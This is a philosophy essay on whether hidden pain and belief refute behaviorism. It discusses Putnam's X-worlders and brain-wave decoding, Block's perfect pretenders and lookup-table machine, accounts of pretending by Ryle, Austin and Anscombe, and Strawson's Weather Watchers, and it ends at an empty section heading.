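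The scheme has to be simple because a long enough codebook, written after the fact, can turn static into *Hamlet*, and the English would then come from the codebook. Present-day researchers face a version of this problem. *Brain-CLIPLM* uses a large language model to build sentences from scalp recordings. Since a language model can write fluent English from very little input, the developers had to show that the recordings contributed information about the particular sentence.

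Even a simple scheme might not be enough. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in his book *Brainstorms*), Dennett asked what it would take for scientists to read a person's beliefs in the brain. Someone who had learned part of the code would have to be able to read new sentences. The sentences would have to fit with one another and with what the person plainly believes. The brain would also have to use them in producing action. The Lord's Prayer written in freckles on a man's back would be a marvel, but we would not have found his beliefs. Dennett also mentions a nerve code in locusts that accurately tracks the position of the wings. The locust apparently doesn't use it, because it flies just as well when experimenters replace the signal with a random one.

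Putnam doesn't rule out that V-waves are a by-product of this kind, with no effects of their own. A careful investigator would check whether the process behind the thought "I mustn't scream" also keeps the X-worlder's face still. If it does, blocking that process should make the X-worlder scream.

A behaviorist may object that "no other likely explanation suggests itself" is not verification. Putnam replied with an example from astronomy. Cadmium produces characteristic spectral lines, and scientists who find those lines in sunlight conclude that the sun contains cadmium, though nobody has tested a sample there. They established this law and many others on Earth, and the assumption that these laws also hold on the sun fits all our observations of it. If we could not apply what we have learned about human brains to X-worlders because they might obey different laws, we could not say what the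 sun contains either.

The comparison is fair, but it makes the inference about X-worlders look safer than it is. Cadmium is the same everywhere, while the X-worlders have a very different history from ours and are odd in exactly the respect we are investigating.

The behaviorist might also suggest that the X-worlders, being so odd, produce misleading V-waves at will to have fun at our expense. Putnam granted that this might be plausible if their brains were quite unlike ours. But suppose their brains are like ours, and scientists know how a human brain looks when someone is in pain and pretending not to be. If the X-worlders' brains look like that, the behaviorist has to claim that they produce V-waves in some other, unspecified way, even though the assumption that their brains work as ours do already fits all the data. Putnam wrote that scientists have to rule out the reasonable alternatives,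 but not every ridiculous theory someone might suggest. Once they have done so, the X-worlders are in the same position as the original super-spartans, who tell us about their pain, except that the X-worlders do so against their will.

### W-waves

The behaviorist can still accuse Putnam of changing what "pain" means. Putnam seems to assume that anyone whose brain is in the same state as that of a human in pain is also in pain. If he would keep this assumption whatever the evidence, he has made it true by definition, and "pain" as he uses it partly means a brain state.

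The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* recounts that Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, had made the same complaint about research on dreams. Some scientists proposed to measure the length of a dream by the sleeper's rapid eye movements. Malcolm answered that our concept of dreaming rests on what people report when they wake, so the scientists were replacing the concept rather than making it more precise. On their approach, someone would have to tell people in the morning whether they had dreamed. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied in 1965, with an argument much like Putnam's, that the simplicity and predictive success of a whole explanatory system can support claims about dreams.

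Putnam replied that he would give up the assumption about brains if the evidence turned against it, and he described such evidence. In his example, scientists detect another kind of wave, W-waves, which come from the brains of X-worlders but not from ours. These also decode into coherent sentences by a simple scheme. In them, the X-worlders gloat that the V-waves have fooled Earthlings into thinking X-worlders are hiding their pain, when they have no pain and are only pretending to hide it. Putnam conceded that we would then doubt whether brain and mind are linked in X-worlders as they are in humans. We might even decide that X-worlders think with some larger structure of which the brain is only a part.

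Putnam therefore thought that any particular link between inner signals and thoughts was open to revision. The only necessary truth here is that a creature in the same state as a human in pain, in all relevant respects, is in pain. Nobody disputes this, but it has little practical use, because we can never be certain that we have thought of every relevant respect. Putnam therefore added a rule that if a creature matches a human in pain in every respect we know to be relevant, and we have no reason to suspect that there are others, we should not postulate any. Before the W-waves are discovered, we should conclude by this rule that the X-worlders are in pain. Afterwards we have reason to suspect another relevant respect, so the rule no longer applies. The rule is advice about how to reason, so following it doesn't change what "pain" means.

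### What the decoding depends on

Putnam's scientists trust their reading of V-waves because they have checked it against what people say they are thinking. Without that check, they would have sentences but not know what role they played in a person's thinking. "I am in agony" might be a memory, a fear, or a line an actor is learning. No cooperative human has ever confirmed a reading of the W-waves, because human brains do not emit them. The W-waves are a good reason to doubt the V-wave readings, but they can't establish by themselves that the X-worlders feel no pain.

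Real decoders need such checks too. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* reports brain recordings from 16 people who had electrodes in their heads for epilepsy treatment. They spoke eight short Japanese sentences aloud or silently. A decoder trained only on speech aloud had an error rate of 46.3 percent on silent speech, almost the same as the 46.6 percent of a decoder trained on silent speech. This is Putnam's procedure on a very small scale, with many mistakes. To score the silent readings, the researchers had to know which sentence each person was supposed to be saying. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used data from 723 people without implants, but these people were reading or listening to known words. Unprompted thoughts are harder to decode. *The current status of foundation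 models in decoding inner speech* notes that without overt behavior, it is difficult to tell even when inner speech begins.

The hidden subjects must also resemble the cooperative ones. If they don't, the scheme may produce gibberish, which would at least show that something was wrong, or it may produce sentences that make sense but are false. Researchers do not assume this resemblance even among humans. They usually train a decoder on many hours of recordings from the person whose brain it will read. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, tested whether they could train a decoder on other people and then transfer it to a new person.

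Putnam could have made this assumption much safer. The X-worlders conceal their pain, but nothing in the story stops them from talking honestly about politics or the multiplication table. Scientists could check their decoding against what X-worlders say about these subjects, then extend it to what they won't discuss. Dennett describes this method when he imagines a brain scientist using a man's open beliefs as a Rosetta Stone for his hidden ones. X-worlders never say the word "pain," so the decoded thoughts would contain one unknown term. It would appear whenever something burned an X-worlder, next to familiar words about screaming and disgrace. Scientists could find out about Ines in the same way. She claims not to know the word "rain," but an unknown term would keep appearing in her thoughts when the sky was dark, along with the words for "sheets" and "soaked." The scientists would then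 need to assume only that an X-worlder's brain handles thoughts about pain much as it handles thoughts about politics, not that X-worlders are like us.

Finally, there must be no better explanation of the signals than pain. For the pain matrix there may well be one. According to the review *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, the same regions respond to harmless stimuli that stand out, which would explain why they were active in people who felt the probe but no pain. Investigators who stopped looking for rival explanations would have missed this, and would keep trusting the V-waves after the W-waves had appeared. But if they insisted on ruling out every conceivable rival, they could never conclude that there is cadmium in the sun.

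### Evidence for a belief and the belief itself

If Putnam is right, other people could know that an X-worlder is in pain even though the X-worlder never shows it. But they could not have learned to read V-waves if everyone had always kept quiet. A defender of a behavior-based view may take this as a sign that behavior is part of what pain and belief are.

For pain, that seems wrong. Putnam distinguishes what people need in order to have the word "pain" from what it takes for someone to be in pain. What people need in order to detect pain is also different from what it takes to be in pain. Similarly, there was cadmium in the sun before anyone heated a sample on Earth and learned to detect it.

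Hidden belief would be harder to detect than hidden pain. Dennett imagines Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Perhaps Sam knows they are poor and is being loyal, or perhaps love has blinded him and he thinks they are good. He would deny the first until he died, so his behavior would be the same either way. Dennett says that even if a scientist could decode Sam's last thought, and it was that he had fathered a great artist, this would not settle the matter, because Sam might have been deceiving himself. V-waves reveal what people say to themselves. That is nearly enough to detect severe pain, which nobody can have without knowing it, but people can be wrong about what they believe.

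Dennett then asks whether Sam must have had one belief rather than the other. He compares the brain to a row of nine light bulbs, whose 512 patterns of on and off can stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who has learned a few can work out the rest. If someone assigned the numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but knowing some of the patterns doesn't help with the others. A brain that worked like the random bulbs would have no general code for scientists to discover. They could interpret each state only by its role in the behavior of the whole system. Dennett concludes that if two interpretations fit that behavior equally well, there is no fact about which is right.

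This conclusion is stronger than the bulbs support, since there is a fact about which number each pattern stands for, even if an outsider can't work it out. Dennett could answer that somebody assigned the numbers, whereas nobody assigned meanings to the states of Sam's brain, so only what those states do could give them a meaning. But much of what they do never shows in Sam's behavior. They may make him wince inwardly at a canvas, or dread an honest review. If both interpretations fit all of this as well as they fit his public conduct, there is plausibly no fact about which belief he has. If they fit only his public conduct equally well, his inner life can determine which is correct. Ines is an easier case, because her silent worry about the sheets makes no sense if she expects a dry day, as an observer might think she does.

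## Perfect pretenders

Sam the art critic may not know what he thinks of his son's paintings, but most people whose behavior misrepresents their beliefs know that it does. Some hide a belief, like the Muscovite of 1937 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and never says so. Others pretend to have a belief they lack. For example, a police informer who approves of the purges might condemn them over a drink to find out who agrees.

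The cases of the Muscovite and the informer raise different objections to a behavior-based view of belief. If the Muscovite can disapprove of the purges without being disposed to act like someone who does, then such dispositions are not necessary for the belief. If the informer can have all those dispositions without the belief, they are not sufficient for it. Block draws the same contrast for pain. Putnam's X-worlders have pain without any disposition to show it, and Block thinks we can just as easily imagine people who are disposed to show every sign of pain but have none.

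Hiding a belief usually means showing a different one, as Ines does when she leaves the washing on the line. If a meeting votes on a resolution praising the purges, the Muscovite has to raise his hand, because leaving it down will give him away. But people can show a belief they don't hold without hiding another. Someone who has never thought about the purges can applaud them with no disapproval to hide.

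### One belief, two desires

Chisholm's objection to behaviorism, which Block also credits to Peter Geach, helps explain how pretenders are possible. Ines's belief about rain makes her take an umbrella only in combination with her other beliefs and her desires. The effect of a desire on behavior likewise depends on beliefs. In Block's example, someone who wants an ice cream cone will probably refuse one if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke. A behaviorist who needs desires to define belief and beliefs to define desire therefore gives circular definitions.

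An account of belief could say only that a believer is disposed to speak up, and allow that many things can prevent it. Schlosser argues that this account avoids the counterexamples but is still incomplete, because it leaves out how a belief combines with a wish to keep quiet, which is part of what beliefs and wishes are.

The technique that avoids the circle by defining mental states together relies on a Ramsey sentence, which replaces the names of the states with variables. Schlosser's example for pain runs roughly as follows:

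S is in pain if and only if there are inner states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that damage to the body tends to cause x₁, x₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning, x₁ also tends to cause x₂ and x₃, and S is in x₁.

Here x₂ is the desire to relieve the pain and x₃ is a belief about how to do it. The sentence isn't circular, because it doesn't use the words "desire" or "belief." A longer sentence could also cover people who hide their pain, by including a further state that stops the wincing. But it would distinguish them from people without pain by their inner states rather than by anything they would do.

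Because behavior depends on desire, we can also construct a pretender by changing only what someone wants. If the Muscovite disapproves of the purges and wants above all to be honest, he condemns them at the meeting. If he still disapproves but wants above all to keep his family alive, he applauds. The informer approves of the purges and would applaud if he wanted to be honest, but he condemns them because he wants to trap dissidents. Applause can come from approval and honesty or from disapproval and fear, so we can't tell what someone believes from applause alone.

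Block describes the general pattern in terms of a preference function, which specifies how much a person wants one outcome compared with another. Someone who has a mental state and normal preferences can have the same behavioral dispositions as someone who lacks the state but gives infinite weight to seeming to have it. The X-worlders give infinite weight to seeming not to be in pain. Block says that all the perfect-actor examples, including Putnam's, grew out of Chisholm's objection.

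The infinite weight is essential to the argument. Chisholm's point shows that any single piece of behavior could have come from a different combination of belief and desire, but not that two different combinations could lead to the same behavior in every possible situation. A frightened man and a sincere supporter may both applaud at a thousand meetings, then behave differently once the danger is over. If nothing could ever outweigh the frightened man's wish to seem loyal, he would keep acting like the supporter, but it isn't obvious that anyone could have a wish like that.

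### A machine that looks up its replies

Block noticed that perfect actors are not counterexamples to one important behaviorist claim, that the right behavior is sufficient for intelligence. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being especially clever. A person who isn't in pain can pretend to be, but it is hard to see how something without thoughts could pretend to think, since keeping up the pretense would require thinking.

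An intelligent being can pretend to be stupid, but it keeps the capacity to answer sensibly, so behaviorists can avoid the problem of pretense by defining intelligence as a capacity rather than a disposition. They can't define belief the same way, because a neighbor who approves of the purges has the same capacity to condemn them as the Muscovite does. Both know the words and would say them if they had the right motive.

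Block wanted to show that behavior is not sufficient for intelligence, so he needed something that behaves intelligently without pretending to be intelligent. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. An hour-long test allows only a finite number of typed conversations. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They might keep the replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

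The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types the fourth sentence. It can go on like this for the whole hour, whatever the judge types. Yet Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a good pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it.

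Nobody could build this machine in the ordinary way. For a rough estimate, Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that behaviorists were trying to say what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute their definition. Dennett suggested adding the condition that an intelligent system must avoid searches that grow this explosively. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his point, because the condition is about what happens inside the system.

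Suppose the judge asks whether it is going to rain. The machine may type "yes," and it will recommend an umbrella if the judge then asks what to wear. But if Block is right that the machine has no thoughts, it doesn't believe that rain is coming. Typing is a small part of behavior, so Block extends the example to a robot. He argues that an intelligent being's senses could register only a limited number of different inputs in a given time, much as a digital picture has a limited number of dots. Programmers could in principle list the possible sequences of these inputs too, with a suitable movement for each.

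The machine is the converse of the X-worlders, since it has the usual behavior without the state of mind. Block calls it an extension of the perfect-pretender example, but he puts "pretends" in quotation marks. In a note he explains that the machine isn't a perfect actor of the kind Chisholm's objection yields, because it has no beliefs or desires to combine. An objection about what pretending requires therefore doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, the machine doesn't help us decide whether someone who does have beliefs could perfectly conceal them.

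### What pretending requires

Rowland Stout, in *Behaviourism*, argues that nobody could pretend completely, because a total pretense would be a way of life and not a pretense. He considers *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens kill people, take over replicas of their bodies and pass themselves off as the victims. Even if the aliens are flawless actors, they are still pretending, because they behave like us only in our company and spend the rest of their time tending their pods and working to wipe out humanity. Stout thinks this other behavior gives their pretense its point. If he is right, a man who applauds the purges all his life, in private and in public, and would applaud them whatever happened, is not a secret critic.

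Gilbert Ryle's (1949) account of pretending in *The Concept of Mind* seems to support this. A pretender, in his view, usually plays the part of someone who is not playing a part. Unlike a corpse, a man pretending to be one is trying to be motionless, and he has to be alive, awake and paying attention. A forger may produce exactly the marks that the signature's owner would, but forging takes an ingenuity that signing doesn't. Ryle held that the pretender does one thing, not two at once, one open and one hidden. But to describe this one performance we have to mention another, as we do when we say that a child is growling like a bear.

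A behaviorist has to explain this difference between the two performances without appealing to their mental causes. Block points out that the same movements can be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they have another. A behaviorist therefore can't just say that the sincere man cheers while the pretender pretends to cheer. A better answer draws on Ryle's example of two men sparring, who go through the motions of a fight but hold back the punishing blows they would land if it were serious. Ryle calls this "a series of calculated omissions to fight." On a behaviorist reading, it is sparring because of what the boxers would do in other circumstances.

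But these examples support a weaker claim than Stout's. Nobody could forge a signature if nobody had ever signed anything, yet a forger need never sign his own name. Similarly, people can pretend to approve of the purges only if there is such a thing as really approving of them. It doesn't follow that every pretender must sometimes stop pretending.

Errol Bedford had proposed that if a man who is acting angry starts smashing the furniture, he has gone too far to be pretending and really is angry. J. L. Austin (1958), in *Pretending*, objected that a man who needs to convince people of his anger might bite the carpet precisely because he is pretending. Austin also described a man who washes windows very well but is really there to note the valuables inside. He is pretending to clean the windows even though he is in fact cleaning them, so a pretense can coincide completely with the genuine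 activity. According to Austin, it is a pretense because the man does it to disguise something else he is really doing.

This gives Stout part of what he needs, since it means that every pretender has something to disguise. But Austin says only that the disguised reality is often behavior, and he also counts emotions and attitudes. He does ask whether someone could pretend to play golf all the way round the course without actually playing golf. The answer seems to be no, because playing golf is mostly a matter of what one does on the course. But the dispute is about whether approving of the purges is also mostly a matter of what one does. Austin touches on lifelong deception when he remarks that we would rather say someone "posed" than "pretended" for twenty years. But he presents this as a nuance of English, and describing the deception with a different verb does little to help a behaviorist.

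Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that even Austin's account of pretending requires too much. He thought that in the basic case a pretender performs in front of other people. Anscombe points out that one can pretend to be angry in a letter, and that a vegetarian in a country that punishes vegetarianism can pretend to eat meat by having a butcher make conspicuous deliveries to the house. She thinks pretending is, roughly, trying to appear to be what you are not. Because the trying is what matters, nobody can pretend by accident, but a man can pretend to be poisoned when, unknown to him, he really has swallowed poison.

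Anscombe also explains why pretenders often give themselves away. Anger has characteristic aims as well as expressions. A man may control his face and voice perfectly and feel no particular agitation while quietly arranging to ruin the person who offended him. To find out whether he is angry, we should look at what he is trying to bring about as well as at his face. Similarly, the vegetarian's neighbors might check what happens to the meat after the butcher leaves.

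If Anscombe is right, a pretender differs from a sincere person by having a certain intention. That intention may show when the pretender rehearses, relaxes in private or stops once the danger is past. To prove that total pretense is impossible, Stout would have to add that an intention that could never show in behavior is not an intention, which is very close to the behaviorism he is defending. He complains that philosophers who appeal to zombies assume from the start that behaviorism is false, but in his own argument he assumes that it is true.

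### Three people who applaud

How much this matters depends on how complete the pretense is. Imagine that Anna, Boris and Viktor all think the purges are wrong but applaud them at meetings. Pavel also applauds, but he thinks the purges are right.

Anna stops pretending when she is alone. At night in her kitchen she curses the radio. A hidden microphone would pick this up, so it counts as overt behavior, and Pavel doesn't do it. Anna is therefore no problem for a behavior-based view. Her disposition is harder to describe exactly, because she would stay quiet in an empty room if she suspected a microphone, and curse freely if she didn't know a policeman was behind the curtain. An exact description would have to mention what she believes about her surroundings, which is Chisholm's problem again. But a behaviorist who claims only that people with different beliefs differ somewhere in their dispositions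 doesn't need an exact description.

Boris is more careful. The walls are thin, so he says nothing against the purges even when he is alone. He would speak his mind if he ever got abroad, but he never gets a passport, and he dies in 1940 without revealing his opinion. A sincere supporter might have done everything he did, and an interpreter who knew only his behavior would take him for one. He is therefore a counterexample to any theory that says actual behavior settles what people believe. He still differs from Pavel in his dispositions, because if both men had reached Paris and felt safe there, Boris would have condemned the purges and Pavel would have defended them.

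Boris and Pavel would not behave differently in every imaginary situation. If the government had fallen, Boris would have denounced the purges, but Pavel might have done so too, either to protect himself or because the trials of the old leaders had changed his mind. A good test has to remove Boris's fear without giving Pavel a new motive or a new opinion. We can't say in general which situations do this without talking about fears, motives and opinions, which is a problem for a behaviorist who hoped to define belief in terms of behavior. Still, Boris and Pavel have different dispositions to overt behavior, even if nobody ever sees the difference.

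Viktor would never stop pretending. He is somewhat hard to imagine, because most pretenders have a reason for pretending that could go away. Boris pretends to stay alive, and would stop if pretending became more dangerous than speaking openly. Stout relies on this possibility when he says super-spartans would express their pain if their reason for hiding it went away. One way to rule it out for Viktor is to give him the infinite preference Block describes, so that he values seeming loyal for its own sake and above everything else. This desire would be very strange, though not much stranger than the X-worlders' sense of honor.

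An ordinary desire can also sustain the pretense if it is combined with a strange belief. Suppose Viktor only wants to survive but takes every sign of safety for a police trap. He thinks that a passport offered to him is bait, and that a newspaper reporting Stalin's death was printed by the police to test him. More reassuring evidence makes him more suspicious. He will then have a reason to pretend in every situation except one that alters his mind or brain. Chisholm's objection covers this version too, since it concerns other beliefs as well as desires.

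To refute the claim that people with the same dispositions have the same beliefs, Viktor only has to match one possible sincere supporter, who need not be Pavel. Viktor has to work out what a loyal citizen would say, while Pavel just says what he thinks, so Viktor might hesitate before he answers. Anscombe says that pretended anger rarely fools a discerning judge, though she allows that a perfect performance is possible. But some sincere supporters speak slowly, and one of them could hesitate in all the same places as Viktor. It is hard to see what would rule that supporter out.

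If nothing Viktor would ever say or do separates him from this supporter, whether he is still pretending depends on what he thinks and feels. If he never has a critical thought, never feels uneasy when he applauds and never plans what to say, then Stout is right. Nothing about Viktor makes him a secret critic, and we have merely called him one. But if he lies awake thinking that the neighbors the police took away were innocent, and silently rehearses the speech denouncing them that he will give in the morning, then he is trying to appear to be what he is not, as Anscombe's account requires, and he has something to disguise, as Austin's does. His pretense does contrast with something, but only with his private thoughts.

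A behaviorist might suggest that Viktor would eventually come to believe an act he had kept up for so long. This does happen to pretenders. Ryle describes a child playing bears who knows in the bright drawing-room that it is a game, feels a little anxious out on the landing, and can't be persuaded that he is safe in a dark passage. Viktor might likewise come to believe his own speeches, but then his opinion of the purges would have changed while his outward dispositions stayed the same, and a behaviorist has to deny that this is possible.

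Stout suggests doubting that such extreme cases involve any hidden state. He argues that a super-spartan, who would not show pain under any circumstances, could not be in unbearable pain, since no one can bear unbearable pain stoically. He then suggests that pain just is the kind of state that becomes unbearable in extreme forms, so perhaps the super-spartan has no pain at all. Even for pain this is doubtful, because people often call a pain unbearable while they are bearing it. The argument fails for belief, because Viktor may be completely certain that his neighbors were innocent, and greater certainty is not harder to keep quiet about, as greater pain is. The behaviorist has to say either that Viktor could not have these thoughts at night or that they make no difference to what he believes, which would make him a sincere supporter of the purges who lies awake over their innocent victims.

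## Strawson's Weather Watchers

Viktor's thoughts stay hidden only because he works at hiding them, but in *Mental Reality* (1994) Galen Strawson imagined creatures whose thoughts stay hidden without effort. The Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground, scattered over the surface of their planet, and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that there is an objective world in space around them. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" because they lack the necessary physiology. Their mental lives have no effects that anyone else could observe, and Strawson adds that they are not even disposed to behave in any way.

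Weather Watchers can't act inside their heads either, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker explain in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). Images and thoughts come to a Weather Watcher, but it can't call one up or decide to think something through. It also doesn't believe it can change the weather. Döring and Eker imagine a Weather Watcher named Wendy who is strongly in favor of a snow shower and averse to rain.

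Strawson's description leaves open whether the Weather Watchers' ancestors could move. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, imagines the "withering away of a further capacity" after the loss of the capacity to act, but these are steps in a thought experiment, not events in the creatures' past. Suppose, though, that their ancestors did walk to shelter when they expected rain, and that the Weather Watchers still have the inner state that sent their ancestors there. A behaviorist could then count that state as expecting rain because it used to make the species take shelter. The case is therefore a better test of behavior-based views if no member of the species has ever moved.

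### What Strawson was attacking

Strawson called his target neobehaviorism. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires* (2007), identifies its hallmark as the assumption that desires are inseparable from dispositions to overt, public action. Philosophers can make this assumption without thinking of themselves as behaviorists. In *Why I evince no worry about super-spartans* (2017), Schwitzgebel doubts that any well-known philosopher was a strict logical behaviorist, and he notes that Ryle ended *The Concept of Mind* with a critique of behaviorism. A neobehaviorist can accept that desires are inner states with causes and effects, but Strawson objects that behavior still has too large a part in the account of what those states are. According to the publisher's synopsis, as reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, he blamed the lingering influence of positivism.

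Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects. Roughley thinks the Weather Watchers are a successful counterexample to one version of it. David Armstrong, a leading functionalist, explained wanting mainly by the actions it causes. But wanting something also makes people notice whatever bears on it, daydream about it, ask about it, and feel pleased or let down by the outcome. A functionalist who counts the noticing, the daydreams and the disappointment can agree that Wendy wants snow, so the story is a problem only for someone who thinks action is essential to wanting.

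For that person, it is a worse problem than Putnam's X-worlders. An X-worlder holds back his winces by effort of will, much as the membranes on Schwitzgebel's guarded planet keep sugar from dissolving. Wendy is suppressing nothing, so neither a change of ideals nor a promise of safety would make her act. She could act only if she were given something she lacks, such as nerves and muscles or new parts of a brain.

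### Would they act if they could?

The natural reply is that this addition is only one more circumstance. A disposition shows only under the right conditions, and one condition for acting is being able to act. Wendy would do something about the snow if she could.

Strawson ruled this out by limiting triggering conditions, the conditions under which a disposition shows itself. They may not include turning the thing into an agent. Without a limit like this, stones would be disposed to laugh, dance and do difficult mathematics, since they would do these things if something first turned them into the right sort of agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone organized it into a man just like him, but nobody thinks the heap is disposed to applaud.

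Elsewhere in *Mental Reality*, Strawson applies a similar standard to experience. He writes that a person in dreamless sleep still counts as an experiencing being because they already have all the equipment experience requires and need only suitable stimulation. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what may count as stimulation. But both rules seem to be based on the idea that a thing's dispositions depend on the equipment it already has, and Wendy has no equipment for acting.

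A paralyzed person seems to lack some of this equipment too, but Milligan thinks that people keep their dispositions when they become paralyzed, and that part of their frustration comes from having dispositions that lead to no action. He treats being disposed to try as being disposed to act. The paralyzed person would try to reach for an umbrella, so they are still an agent, though an incapacitated one. Since a cure would not turn a non-agent into an agent, we can say what the person would do if cured without breaking Strawson's limit.

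On this way of drawing the line, Wendy's case depends on whether she could try to act. If she lacked only muscles, her brain might still send out commands that had no effect. She would then be like someone paralyzed from birth, and a surgeon who gave her muscles would be helping an existing agent. Strawson's limit would not apply, and the neobehaviorist could say that she had been disposed to act all along. The argument therefore needs the stipulation that Wendy can't perform mental acts. The limit applies to her only because a creature that can't even call up an image of snow has no means of trying.

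Wendy also differs from the heap of chemicals. Whoever organized the heap into a copy of Milligan would be supplying both his love of Wagner and his hands. Wendy already favors snow, so someone who made her an agent would seem to supply only the means of acting on that attitude. Strawson's limit treats the two cases alike, and it is not obvious that it should.

### Dispositions to acquire dispositions

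Michael Smith, who had defended a dispositional view of desire, replied to Strawson in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). One point in dispute was how to describe someone who wants something but has no idea that anything could bring it about, such as a man who wants some past event to have gone differently. He doesn't believe that he can change the past, so he does nothing. If he came to believe that he could, he would try. Strawson held that, until then, the man has only a disposition to acquire a disposition to act. According to Milligan, Smith treated the distinction between this and a disposition to act as a quibble.

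Milligan sides with Strawson. He argues that if the conditions that trigger a disposition could include any change of mind, we could say that Gandhi had a disposition to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to kill people if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the time was right. We would lose the difference between Gandhi and Jack the Ripper. Milligan therefore adds his own restriction that the triggering conditions may not include a change in the person's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring about a desired outcome.

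The Gandhi example supports the first half of this limit but not the second. We have to change Gandhi's values to make him a murderer. But a doctor who doesn't know which drug will cure a patient, and would give it as soon as she found out, keeps the same values throughout. It is natural to say she was disposed all along to do whatever she thought would help. If so, Smith is right about the doctor, and probably about the man who wants a different past. But both are already agents, so their cases don't settle whether Wendy, whom Strawson's own limit excludes, has a disposition to act.

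Smith and Strawson also disagreed about desires that seem to rule out acting on them. Döring and Eker trace such cases to Strawson's book and to *Replies to Noam Chomsky, Pierre Jacob, Michael Smith, and Paul Snowdon* (1998), his answer to Smith in the same journal issue. In Timothy Schroeder's version, someone wants a committee to decide in his favor without his doing anything about it. If wanting this disposed him to bring it about, the desire would defeat itself. Yet people often have such desires, as when a parent wants a child to pass an exam unaided.

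Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, argues that passive desires are no exception to the link between desire and action once we examine what the person wants. Döring and Eker show how the link might hold. The man will refrain from anything he regards as interfering, and if he hears that a well-connected uncle plans to make phone calls on his behalf, he will ask the uncle not to. This seems a good answer, but it relies on the man being able to do things like pick up a telephone, which Wendy can't. The Weather Watchers therefore remain the more difficult of Strawson's examples for a dispositional view.

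### Dispositions that can never show

Döring and Eker hold that anyone who desires that p is disposed to perform an act when they take it to be conducive to p. They include mental acts as well as bodily ones, and they don't claim that this disposition is all there is to desiring. In their view, Wendy can meet this condition because she can have a disposition that could not possibly show itself.

They compare two statements about her:

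1. If Wendy thought that imagining a snow shower would help to bring one about, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a snow shower.
2. If Wendy thought that imagining a rain shower would help to bring one about, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a rain shower.

Given that Wendy favors snow and is averse to rain, the first seems true and the second false, other things being equal. On the standard theory of such conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible situations where A holds that are most like the actual one. But if it is impossible for Wendy to make herself imagine anything, there are no such situations. The theory then counts every conditional of this kind as automatically true, so these conditionals can't distinguish her attitude toward snow from her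 attitude toward rain.

Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory. They imagine John, who loves the Belle Époque and has no interest in the early Middle Ages. Even if travel into the past is impossible, it seems true that John would visit the Belle Époque if he could, and false that he would visit the early Middle Ages. They also point out that a Weather Watcher's incapacity may not be absolute. If it depends only on how these creatures happen to be built, some change to their brain chemistry might enable them to perform mental acts, and the standard theory would then pose no problem.

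The example of John is convincing, but John already has a way of turning preferences into action. If someone gave him a time machine, he would set its dial as he sets his alarm clock. Wendy has no such connection between what she favors and what she does. Whoever gave her the power to imagine things at will would have to connect it to her existing attitudes, and could connect it so that the thought of bringing about snow made her picture rain. Döring and Eker would presumably answer that this would be the wrong connection, because a power to act should serve its owner's wants. But then the first conditional is true because we have already described Wendy as wanting snow and stipulated that her new power would serve her wants, so it gives us no independent way to find out which attitude she has.

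Döring and Eker argue that the Weather Watchers can have dispositions to act, but deny that they have desires. They say that a person who thinks nothing he or she could do in any possible situation would help to bring something about can't desire it, only wish for it. English seems to mark the difference, since one can say "I wish that he were here" but not "I want that he were here." The Weather Watchers know that they can't affect the weather, so they can only have wishes about it.

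This is less damaging to Strawson than it may seem. The examples from grammar concern things the speaker takes to be out of reach, such as the presence of someone who is absent. A child who is sure that nobody can control the weather can still say, in correct English, "I want it to snow tomorrow." Döring and Eker take their condition to capture the familiar idea that people desire only what they regard as a possible future outcome. Snow tomorrow is such an outcome for Wendy, even though she will not cause it.

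The condition also has an odd consequence if the Weather Watchers cannot think of themselves as acting at all. Döring and Eker mention this possibility and add that Strawson seems content with either version of the story. A Weather Watcher with no idea of action never thinks that its actions would be useless, so it meets the condition and can have desires. If it later grasped what acting is and realized that it could never act, its desire for snow would turn into a wish, although it might be just as pleased by the first flakes.

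Milligan uses a story about friendship to defend desires that a person can do nothing to fulfill. Mr. X has worked for years on a theory that some strange stuff on a distant planet is water. His friend Mr. Y has no interest in the planet but badly wants X to be right. Once Y understands the theory, he wants the stuff to be water, for X's sake. This desire has what Milligan calls a borrowed seriousness, though by itself it might look too idle to count. Y can do nothing to make the theory true, and he need not feel frustrated about that, so we can't even say that he is disposed to pace the room. Calling his attitude a wish rather than a desire would not make it less serious. We could say the same of the Weather Watchers, who care about their weather for its own sake.

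### Pleasure in place of action

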